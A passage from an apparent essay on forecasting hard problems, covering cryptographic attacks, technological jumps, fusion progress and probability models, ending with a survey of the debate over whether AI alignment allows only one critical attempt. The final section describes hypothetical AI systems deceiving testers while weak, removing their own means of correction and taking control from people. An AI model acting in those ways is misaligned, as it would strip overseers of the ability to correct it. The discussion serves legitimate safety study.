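| ML-KEM | 2017 | 2026: faster in theory, but only at sizes nobody uses | Still the standard |
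| HAWK | 2022 | 2026: effective key size halved | Withdrawn |

The age of a design is a poor guide to how long it will last. Rainbow failed after 17 years, although the oldest design in the table has held up well, which is some evidence that long survival matters.

With some ciphers, attackers' progress is visible before a full break. AES with its shortest keys scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers test attacks on versions with fewer rounds. The number of rounds they can break is a rough measure of progress, and the remaining rounds are a safety margin. Claude's attack on AES reaches seven rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still impractical, and it doesn't break the full cipher.

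A large advance can occur even when the number of rounds broken stays the same. LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds. According to Anthropic, the best earlier attack on a 13-round version took 2⁸⁶ steps, too many to carry out in practice, while Claude found one that takes under an hour on a desktop computer.

Cryptographers deal with this uncertainty by planning for their codes to fail. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes cryptography as a field designed around its own possible obsolescence. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) surveys ways to build systems that can switch codes without interrupting service. The panel also recommends hybrids, which combine two codes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each code had a 10% chance of being broken and the two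 risks were independent, the chance of both being broken would be 1%. But the risks may be linked, since an AI model that can break one code may also be good at breaking the other.

Adoption of the new codes is much easier to measure. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) lists the standards that products must stop using and those that should replace them. US agencies must switch their most important systems to new methods of setting up keys by the end of 2030 and to new signatures by the end of 2031. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reports that 73% of the human traffic on its network already has post-quantum encryption. These figures show how quickly people are adopting the new codes, much as WHO's country counts tracked the decline of smallpox, but they could not reveal an undiscovered fatal flaw in ML-KEM.

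### Looking for other early efforts

Cryptographers found a source of feedback years before the threat arrived. The 2020 survey by AI Impacts that rated Szilárd so highly offers a rough idea of how common this is. It looked for efforts, made at least a decade ahead of a problem, that resembled work on risks from advanced AI. One researcher rated each lead out of 10 on seven criteria:

- how many years ahead people acted
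- how new the threat was
- whether scientists in general were unconcerned about it
- whether the solution required a complex prediction
- whether the solution was specific to that threat
- how little feedback people had while developing the solution
- how severe the threat was

The first and sixth criteria carried about two-thirds of the weight. A high feedback score meant little feedback. The average was 3.8, so people usually had a fair amount, and no case scored above 7. Some feedback came from unexpected places. Switzerland planned a mountain stronghold against invasion and learned which weapons and tactics worked by watching other countries' wars. People preparing New Orleans for a hurricane like Katrina could learn from earlier storms.

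The survey found no clear example of people solving a severe, complex problem decades ahead without feedback, similar experience or wide scientific concern. The researcher judged six cases worth a closer look, including Open Quantum Safe, a project to develop software that resists quantum computers. It scored 6.80, second among the 20 leads to Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance. The researcher also looked into a 2006 conference on post-quantum cryptography but could not find enough information in 45 minutes to score it.

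In 2013, MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, had sponsored a similar search by Jonah Sinick, who examined only a few cases and drew no confident conclusions. He thought Szilárd's secret patent on the chain reaction had required little foresight, and he listed the history of cryptography as worth investigating but did not get to it. One of his cases shows how an early effort can go wrong without feedback. The chemist Svante Arrhenius modelled global warming more than a century ago, but he expected it to benefit people and underestimated how fast they would burn fossil fuels. If people had burned more because of his views, they would probably have done harm.

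AI Impacts offered two readings of its results. One is that feedback is abundant, even where people expect none, so those preparing for advanced AI will probably get some too. The other is that AI risk is unusual and work on it gets very little feedback. To support the second reading, the survey cites arguments that people will have only one chance to control a powerful AI system.

The survey doesn't show which reading is right. Its leads came from web searches, colleagues and a bounty for suggestions, and efforts that never got any feedback may have left fewer traces. The researcher's high estimates of the scores were also 80% above the low ones on average.

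Post-quantum cryptography supports the first reading, but only for threats that people can imitate in advance. A cryptographer who attacks a lattice code on paper faces the same mathematical problem as someone who later attacks it with a quantum computer. Switzerland's planners could not imitate their threat as closely, because an invader might not fight as other armies had. For AI, which reading applies depends on how closely researchers can reproduce the dangerous behaviour of future systems in systems they can safely test.

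## What the cases share, and what a lack of visible progress proves

The four questions about progress measures, feedback, kept gains and jumps have very different answers across the six historical cases.

| Case | Progress measure | Feedback | Gains kept | Trend or jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Lift and control, followed by few people outside the Wrights' circle | Within minutes or days | Yes, from glider to glider | 1903 on trend, 1905 a jump in distance |
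| Protein shapes | A reliable score, nearly flat for over a decade | Every two years | Yes, in published methods and data | Jump |
| Mathematical problems | Several, mostly misleading | On whether a step was valid, rarely on whether it was useful | Yes | Mostly jumps |
| Atomic bomb | Good for the reactor, poor for the bomb | On the parts, and once on a whole bomb | Yes | Jump |
| Smallpox | None for the vaccine, a good one for eradication | Within weeks of each outbreak | Yes, unless the disease returned | Eradication on trend by country, not by cases |
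| New cryptography | Good for adoption, none for a code's distance from failure | From attacks on paper, before the threat exists | Yes, in the standards | Adoption gradual, attacks often jumps |

In every case, people got feedback on at least part of the problem and kept what they gained. Useful measures of progress were much rarer. During the eradication of smallpox, an outsider could have used one to judge how much work remained, but in most of the other cases the measure was flat, misleading or known to only a few people. The cases therefore give much stronger support to the idea that hard problems need a mechanism of progress than to the idea that informed people can see it working.

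These six cases are a poor sample, though, because nearly all of them ended in success. We can't tell from them how often people have feedback, keep their gains and still fail. Larger datasets correct for some of this bias.

### How common jumps are

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If the next record, five years later, is 800, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so it counts as a jump of 95 years.

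The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the length of bridges to the strength of chess programs. They found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of which were more than a century's progress. Many of these jumps occurred in trends so irregular that it was hard to say what to expect next. Only 14 were both larger than a century's progress and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one of them.

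Even 32% is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They call their result a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate count that found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

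Jumps also depend on what people measure. Of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height, 11 had a jump of more than a century's progress. None of the six that came close to measuring what the work was for, such as how well a treatment cured syphilis, had a jump that large. Six trends are too few to prove much, but a plausible reason for the difference is that anyone with enough money can build something unusually big. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years.

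Other jumps happen when steady progress crosses a threshold. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic non-stop at about four times their speed. Aeroplanes had been getting faster too, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. Grace points out that if the Wrights' first machine had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Anyone who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes separately could have foreseen the record.

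This explanation is easy to overuse. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that people can always pick a time window and a measure that fit the story they want to tell. This is the hindsight objection again, so a smoother measure counts only if people could have known beforehand to watch it.

On average, large and clear jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in AI Impacts' trends. Extrapolating a trend is therefore a reasonable way to forecast most technologies, but it will sometimes be wrong by a century or more.

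### Long waits tend to get longer

AI Impacts chose its trends by hand. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, used much larger datasets that others had gathered. They studied 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing. For every task, they listed the attempts in order and marked each one that set a new record.

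Records came in bursts, and most attempts fell within a few long periods without one. They became rarer as attempts accumulated, but more slowly than if each attempt had been an independent random draw. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait was likely to be.

Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a simple model. A solution has many components, each with its own score. Some attempts start from scratch and draw a new random score for every component. The others try to improve one component of the best solution so far, moving on to the next when they succeed. Small improvements therefore tend to follow one another until the search reaches a component that is hard to improve, and then the records stop.

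Let *n* be the number of attempts so far and *Q* the number since the last record. The chance that the next record will take at least *w* more attempts is roughly

*P*(*W* ≥ *w*) ≈ 1/(1 + *w*/*n*) × 1/(1 + *w*/*Q*)

If a field has made 1,000 attempts and the last record came ten attempts ago, the chance of another within the next 100 is about 92%. If the last record came 300 attempts ago, the chance is about 32%.

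So a plateau is evidence that the plateau will continue, as people who make the steady-progress claim would expect. But the formula counts attempts rather than years, so a plateau can end quickly if people start making attempts much faster. The formula also predicts records, many of which are tiny improvements, and a field can set hundreds of them without solving its problem. Every task in the sample had a performance score, and about 85% of the attempts came from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, so we can infer little from the results about problems for which nobody has a measure of progress.

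The same data support the idea that keeping gains matters. In one series of programming contests, the organisers let everyone see the leading solutions throughout the early contests, but hid them for the first two days of later ones. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see and build on each other's work.

### Discoveries made more than once

If several people make the same discovery at about the same time, the field was probably ready for it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that most discoveries happen this way and listed 264 examples. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale using citations.

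They looked for papers that had displaced an earlier one. Let *N*ᵢ be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ the number that cite only the references. The paper's disruption index is

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 130 cite only the older work, *D* is (60 − 10)/200, or 0.25. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with a *D* above 0.2 and at least 100 citations, then grouped those that had displaced the same reference. For instance, papers by Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel.

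Most groups were small, but a few were far larger than chance would produce if every discovery were equally likely to have extra discoverers. Merton's list and two others showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, and that funding and collaboration affect how and when they happen.

This supports the view that breakthroughs depend on accumulated work, but citations are only indirect evidence of independent discovery. One of the paper's main examples pairs Francis Crick and James Watson's account of DNA with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's, although Crick and Watson had seen some of Franklin's data. The sample also includes only breakthroughs that happened, so it can't show that any other breakthrough is coming.

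Several teams can be close to the same discovery without any visible sign of it. Two teams independently found attacks on the signature scheme HAWK in 2026, though nobody could have told from its survival until then that an attack was near.

### Fusion power after decades of progress

The malaria case shows that years of measurable gains can end well short of the goal. Fusion research has made even more impressive gains over a much longer period, but nobody has yet sold electricity from fusion.

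Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. The fuel has to be hot enough and dense enough, and hold its heat for long enough. Physicists multiply the three quantities together to get the triple product:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects the results of decades of experiments. In tokamaks, which use magnets to hold the fuel in a ring, the triple product rose from 2.0 × 10¹⁶ in 1969 to 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995, a factor of about 40,000, or a doubling every 20 months.

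The 1995 result is still the record for tokamaks. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, should beat it by a factor of about nine, but not until around 2039. In 1995, extrapolating the average pace of progress would have put that gain at about 2001, and extrapolating the slower pace since 1984 would have put it at about 2008. The next big step needed a much larger machine, and recent experiments on older machines had other aims, such as running for longer, so the long plateau doesn't mean that physicists ran out of ideas.

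The triple product can also mislead. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but extra density can't make up for fuel that is too cold. One American experiment reached a triple product above 10²¹ at a temperature far too low for a large energy gain.

The biggest recent advances in fusion came from lasers. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, 192 beams compress a tiny capsule of fuel. In August 2021 a shot released 1.3 megajoules, 25 times the facility's 2018 record and eight times its yield that spring, according to Research & Development World. In December 2022 another shot released 1.5 times the energy the lasers delivered to the target, making it the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than its target received. These jumps came within a long programme, when the fuel began to heat itself.

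Once the fuel ignited, the triple product stopped being a useful measure for NIF. The triple product falls in the best shots, because the fuel burns so strongly that it flies apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore switch to energy gain, the energy released divided by the energy delivered. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, gives the record as 8.6 megajoules released from 2.08 delivered, a gain of 4.13, on 7 April 2025. Yields rose and fell before then. IFPiLM, a Polish fusion institute, lists yields of 3.9, 2.4, 3.4, 5.2, 4.1 and 5.0 megajoules between the summer of 2023 and the record shot in *Igniting the future*.

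The record still stood in November 2026, when *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) reported on a capsule design that had raised the neutron yield up to 2.2-fold over the closest comparable shot. Livermore has lowered the lasers' maximum energy while it repairs them. It plans an upgrade that could allow yields above 30 megajoules.

A gain of 4.13 compares the energy released by fusion only with the laser energy that reaches the target. The lasers use far more energy than the fusion releases. A power plant would also have to fire its lasers perhaps 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*, whereas NIF had achieved ignition only ten times by October 2025. Neither the triple product nor the energy gain measures progress on these engineering problems.

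Fusion companies are promising electricity soon. ABC Color's *La fusión nuclear acelera impulsada por la inversión privada* (2026) reports that Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft from 2028 and that Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to start a plant in Virginia between 2030 and 2032. Private investment has passed $14.2 billion. But Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) notes that such contracts depend on technologies that have not yet delivered commercial electricity, and that nobody has demonstrated all the parts of a fusion power plant working together.

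If these companies succeed, fusion will be an example of steady progress that led to a solution after a long delay. It already shows that a measure of progress can rise 40,000-fold without indicating when the solution will come. Good results can therefore mislead people about timing as much as a lack of visible progress can.

### When silence is surprising

What a lack of visible progress proves depends on how likely it would be if a solution were on its way. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, everyone can see each step when it happens, and the steps come at random at an average of one a year. The chance of seeing none in ten years is then

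*e*^(−10) ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. Anyone who believed this and then watched ten years go by without a step should conclude that they were wrong about the steps or about their pace.

Now suppose that the solution takes a single insight, which has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance of ten years without visible progress is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. People should expect to see no progress until the insight comes, so the lack of it is almost no evidence of how far away the solution is. The chance of a solution in the next ten years is about 40%, however long they have already waited.

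Under the two models, ten years without visible progress can be a reason for more optimism about the next ten. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that the problem needs 20 steps and a 1% chance that it needs a single insight. At the start, they should put the chance of a solution within ten years below 1%, because 20 steps will almost never happen that fast. After ten years without visible progress, the 20-step model is so implausible that they should be more than 99% sure of the single insight. They should then put the chance of a solution in the next ten years at 40%.

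The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on there being only two possibilities. A third is that nobody will ever make progress. If this person starts with 98% on the 20 steps and 1% on each of the others, ten years without visible progress leave about 62% on the third possibility and 37% on the insight. The chance of a solution in the next ten years is then 15%. A lack of visible progress can rule out rapid visible steps, but it can barely distinguish a hopeless problem from one that needs a single insight, because both look the same from outside.

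The steps may also be hidden. If outsiders notice only one step in ten, the chance that they see nothing in ten years rises from 0.005% to 37%, even though the people doing the work will, on average, have completed ten of the 20 steps. Work on both Wiles's proof and the atomic bomb was hidden from outsiders in this way.

A lack of visible progress lowers the chance of a solution soon by much more when the solution needs many steps and everyone would see them. Suppose someone is unsure of the pace and gives a pace of *λ* steps a year a probability density of *e*^(−*λ*), so that they think slow paces are more likely than fast ones and expect one step a year on average. At first they should put the chance of finishing 20 steps within ten years at about 15%. After ten years without a step, they should expect one step every 11 years, and the chance of finishing all 20 in the next ten years falls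 to about one in three million. Eradicating smallpox was a problem of this kind, since health workers could not have cleared the disease from 31 countries without anyone noticing.

### What the length of the wait can tell us

Often people don't know how many steps a problem needs, only that others have tried for a long time and failed. They can still roughly estimate the chance of success in a given year if they assume that it is the same every year and that, before anyone tried, every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

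If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of failing for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p*, that comes to 1/(*n* + 1). After *n* years of failure, the chance of failing for another *m* is therefore

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

A problem that has gone unsolved for 50 years has about a 16% chance (10/61) of being solved in the next ten.

The second factor in Yin and Wang's formula has almost the same form, since 1/(1 + *w*/*Q*) equals *Q*/(*Q* + *w*). Both imply a rule of thumb that the remaining wait has about an even chance of being longer than the wait so far.

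This rule would have done badly on the Riemann hypothesis. After 167 years without a proof, it gives only about a 0.07% chance of one in any 40-day period, close to Claude's forecast. A rule based on calendar years doesn't account for how hard people are trying, and AI models had just begun to test ideas at a rate no group of mathematicians could match.

Effort is a better unit when it changes this much. Suppose a problem needs somewhere between 1 and 1,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold range is equally likely, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100. If people have spent 10 researcher-years without success, the answer must lie between 10 and 1,000. The chance that another 10 will be enough is

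ln(20/10) / ln(1,000/10) = ln 2 / ln 100 ≈ 15%

Under this model, ten more researcher-years are worth far more to a neglected problem than to a popular one. After 100 researcher-years on a problem, another ten would have only a 4% chance of solving it.

### How far the estimates depend on the starting assumptions

The two estimates of about 15% look reassuringly similar, but that is a coincidence. Reasonable changes to the assumptions move them a long way.

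| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| **After 50 unsolved years, in the next ten** | |
| Yearly chance anywhere from 0 to 100% | 16% |
| Yearly chance anywhere from 0 to 1% | 4.5% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100%, but a 10% chance at the start that the problem is unsolvable | 2.5% |
| **After 10 researcher-years, with 10 more** | |
| Difficulty from 1 to 1,000 researcher-years | 15% |
| Difficulty from 1 to 100 | 30% |
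| Difficulty from 1 to 1,000,000 | 6% |
| Difficulty from 1 to 1,000, but a 10% chance at the start that the problem is unsolvable | 13% |

The estimate based on years is probably too high for most hard problems. It treats every yearly chance of success as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, and nobody would expect that of a problem they considered hard. For someone who thinks the yearly chance can't be above 1%, the estimate falls to 4.5%.

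Failure is stronger evidence that a problem is unsolvable when people had reason to expect an early solution. In the model that treats every yearly chance of success as equally likely, a solvable problem has only a 1 in 51 chance of remaining unsolved for 50 years, so 50 years of failure raise a 10% suspicion that the problem is unsolvable to 85%. In the model based on effort, a solvable problem has a two-thirds chance of remaining unsolved after its first ten researcher-years, so failure over that period raises the same suspicion only to 14%.

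The upper limit on difficulty is the hardest number to defend. Raising it from 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years cuts the estimate from 15% to 6%, and usually nobody has evidence for either figure. The lower limit no longer affects the estimate once people have spent more than that many researcher-years on the problem.

None of these estimates is close to zero, so a long period without visible progress doesn't justify saying that a problem will stay unsolved. But they also offer little hope of meeting a deadline. If every yearly chance of a solution is assumed equally likely at the outset, a problem that has lasted 50 years needs another 51 for an even chance of being solved, and another 459 for a 90% chance. In the model based on effort, a 90% chance takes a total of about 630 researcher-years, 63 times what people have put in so far. Anyone who needs the answer within ten years, and knows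 only how long the problem has lasted, should plan for probably not having it.

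## AI alignment: the argument that the decisive attempt allows no second try

A deadline limits how many attempts people can make, but they can learn from every failure until it arrives. Some researchers think AI alignment is harder than that. They see it as a one-attempt problem, in which failure of the decisive attempt rules out another. Their argument has four steps:

1. People usually solve engineering problems by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.
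2. A misaligned AI system that is capable enough could take control away from people for good, and then nobody could fix the mistake.
3. Until that point, people can experiment only on systems too weak to do this, and what they learn may not apply to stronger ones.
4. So the usual way of solving problems is missing where failure would cost most.

The argument allows for a lot of progress before the decisive attempt, because alignment researchers get feedback from systems that are safe enough to study. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that ordinary science could overcome every difficulty he listed if it had 100 years and unlimited retries. His pessimism therefore depends heavily on the lack of retries.

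### How trial and error can fail

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that people will probably survive if trial and error can handle alignment, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on the ways it might fail. Two were already well known: AI systems might improve so suddenly that people have to get the first dangerous one right, or a system might behave well to deceive its testers. Wentworth adds three more that require neither sudden improvement nor deception.

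One way trial and error can fail is that people hide problems instead of fixing them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers write programs that fail silently, so the dashboard improves while the customers' experience gets worse. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train AI systems, has the same flaw. People rate a system's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This corrects the mistakes that raters notice but favours the ones they overlook, so their ratings become misleading.

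Organisations hide problems all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth argues that this is because 20th-century technology could not easily wipe out humanity, however badly people managed the technology.

People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that they can build in a garage. The design works, and they share it online. They never thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing it would not have prompted them to ask. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but it also caused harm that appeared only after decades of large-scale use and that a laboratory test would not have revealed.

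Asking an AI system what to look for helps only if people can check the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another says that the work is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right.

The third difficulty is that trial and error selects for whatever people measure. In an example Wentworth takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants can't do this, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. People in most fields know fairly well what they want, but Wentworth argues that in alignment, working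 that out is part of the problem.

None of these difficulties alone makes failure final. Countries stopped using leaded petrol, for example, once they understood the harm. A hidden problem rules out a second try only if the damage becomes irreversible before anyone notices it.

One reader replied to Wentworth that feedback comes in degrees. Fields differ in how quickly it arrives and how good it is, and researchers can often recast a problem to get more. For example, they want an AI system to report what it knows even when nobody can check. They turned this problem into an exercise in which one person proposes a method and others invent a simple case where it would fail, which requires no dangerous AI. Another commenter agreed, and said the main reason to study the inner workings of AI systems is to make hidden problems visible.

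But a recast alignment problem, unlike a cryptographer's attack on paper, may lack the feature that makes the original dangerous. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers starting with a moderately powerful AI system that mostly lets people correct it, and carefully improving it until it always does. Though sympathetic to the idea, the paper calls it reckless to try to build a superintelligence this way and says the attempt would probably fail.

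### Two probes that nobody could repair

Yudkowsky made the argument again in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two of his main examples are space probes.

Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976. Its designers knew that nobody could go there to repair it, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, controllers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to undo the mistake. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing but never regained contact.

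The radio link let engineers fix many kinds of error, but not an error in the link itself. Correcting an AI system after release also depends on having a way to change it. A faulty change could remove that ability, and a capable, misaligned system might have reason to remove it.

NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe launched in 1992, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the feed lines during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. On the ground, engineers can spin a probe in a centrifuge and test it in a vacuum chamber, but they can't keep it weightless for 11 months while vapour builds up in its pipes.

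NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics almost exactly and had spent years preparing. Yudkowsky accepts that the mission would have failed much sooner without all this, but it still failed. One commenter asked whether understanding the valve better could have saved the probe. It might have, but nobody knew beforehand that the valve was the part to worry about.

Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA was, because they understand the inside of an AI system far less well than NASA understood space. A valve also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a capable AI system might not. Someone who is honest with ten dollars may steal a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. An AI system could make the same calculation, so its good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of what it will do when it is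 strong. Langley's model aeroplanes also misled him about his full-size machine, but an AI system could mislead its developers deliberately.

He uses his third example, the fall of France in 1940, to answer people who say developers will get many attempts because they will release many systems. French soldiers fought many small battles and could learn from each, but Germany came through the Ardennes too fast for France to use the lessons. A project can survive many small mistakes and still allow only one overall attempt.

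In the discussion below the essay, a reader asked whether this makes every threat to humanity a one-attempt problem. Another answered that it depends on whether the first attempt prevents a second. If a rocket sent to deflect an asteroid misses, people can send another if there is time, so they face only a deadline. If they build a shield close to the Earth, they find out whether it works when the asteroid hits it, which is too late to build another.

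The examples show that a single attempt can fail despite great care, but not how often this happens. Having only one attempt makes failure worse, but doesn't necessarily make it likely. Yudkowsky picked missions that ended in failure, and he himself writes that space engineers' methods succeed more often than not. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before the update that ended its mission. Another commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt at its invasion, and succeeded.

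### A landing that worked the first time

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example of a complex technical project that people got right on the first try. He says people generally manage this by practising in safer settings that resemble the dangerous one closely enough.

NASA's preparations fit this description well. Robotic probes had already landed on the Moon. Astronauts orbited it in December 1968, and in May 1969 another crew flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. When Apollo 11 landed that July, only the final descent, the time on the surface and the take-off were new to a crew. The same physics governed the rehearsals and the landing, so NASA had good reason to expect the rehearsal results to apply to the landing. The physicists who built the untested uranium bomb had similarly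 relied on theory and partial tests.

The astronauts had only one attempt at the Moon landing, but NASA could have tried again after a disaster. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Mars Observer, which was a single attempt for its managers but not for humanity. Humanity's survival has never depended on a space mission, so these comparisons understate the stakes in alignment.

According to Carlsmith, the real worry about alignment is that people can't rehearse in this way. He distinguishes this from the claim that there is only one attempt. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water also couldn't learn from the attempt if the water contained deadly poison, but people drink without fear because they have good reason to think it is safe.

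### What the critics accept

Carlsmith agrees that a decisive attempt would occur if AI systems became able to take over the world. He doesn't think a single system will inevitably reach this position, because the rest of the world could stay strong enough to stop it. It is harder to keep a group of systems from becoming able to take over together, since people would probably rely on some of them to restrain the others. Systems could also take over without coordinating, if many of them seized power within a short time.

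There may be no clear decisive moment either. Carlsmith notes that each new system might have a better chance of taking over than the last. People might not realise that the decisive attempt had begun, and if it went well, they might face another with the next system.

Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, replied to Yudkowsky's earlier list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can probably build valuable products without solving it, so ordinary failures won't force them to solve it in time. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal beforehand, for instance by creating small-scale versions of alignment failures and studying deception before it becomes catastrophic. He also doesn't expect developers to make one leap from weak systems to strong ones, because they can keep training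 their systems as these gradually become more intelligent.

Christiano thinks the lack of a second try makes the problem much harder for institutions but affects the science less. The Chernobyl disaster may illustrate the difference. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had calculated how this type of reactor could explode and described it in secret reports. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive and told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions, but the control system did not display a value the operators needed to do so. If the commenter is right, Soviet scientists had learned what they needed to know, but their institutions did not act on it adequately.

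Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to correct them. He set out his view more fully in reply to Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, arguing that each level of capability carries some chance of a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. Work with weaker systems can substantially reduce this chance, depending on how much time researchers have, how well they use it and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. The process repeats at each level until either a catastrophe happens or people have AI systems that can safely handle the problem from then on.

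Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a related objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with today's techniques would be disastrous. But he expects that, before anyone builds one, researchers will work with much stronger systems than today's and see them do unintended things with noticeably bad results. He thinks this will give researchers many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that the book says almost nothing about why those opportunities would not help. He still thinks developers are not on track to justify confidence that powerful AI is safe.

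*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects to dividing history into before and after superintelligence. AI systems will surpass people at different skills at different times, and people will have better AI tools as this happens. If nothing learned before superintelligence counts as evidence, no experiment could change a pessimist's mind.

### How much of the learning carries over

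Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but he doubts that they can learn enough. One of his defenders compared the critics to someone who, when an artist asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent, replies that sales bring in money.

Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, concluded that the two sides disagree about how much learning transfers from weaker systems to dangerous ones. He thinks the 2026 essay does not contain arguments that could settle this, and Marks agrees. This seems right. Those who replied accept that trial and error is the usual method, and mostly accept that a catastrophic failure could be final. They dispute how badly the third step limits what people can learn in advance. The argument shows that developers can't safely rely on trial and error alone, but it doesn't show that they will fail.

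Greenblatt points out that researchers can study a type of misalignment if it appears early. If it appears late, they may have well-behaved and quite capable AI systems to help them prepare. The worst case is a problem that first appears when AI systems can already take over. Another commenter expects many of the central difficulties to first appear then.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives an example of a problem that earlier devices could not reveal. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors improved on it. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot developed the first steam-powered vehicle, which had no brakes, and he allegedly crashed it into a wall. He could not have learned of this danger from seventy years of work on pumps, because pumps are stationary. Someone with experience of heavy carts might have warned him, so the missing knowledge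 may have existed in another field.

A reader of that essay objected that new failures can appear at any step without being likely at every step. If they were likely at every step, nobody could extend a technology with confidence. The essay does not establish how likely such failures are in AI, but it gives a roughly 10% chance that misaligned AI will cause human extinction even if alignment proves easy and the methods carry over.

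The numbers show how much carry-over matters. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of catastrophe at the *i*-th critical attempt, the chance of getting through *n* independent attempts is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

A researcher at the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, noted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay that two attempts, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, are more likely than not to end in disaster. The chance of disaster would be lower if lessons from weaker systems removed part of the risk from each attempt.

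| Risk removed by earlier lessons | Chance of surviving 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 44% | 2% |
| Half | 83% | 69% | 16% |
| Nine-tenths | 97% | 93% | 71% |

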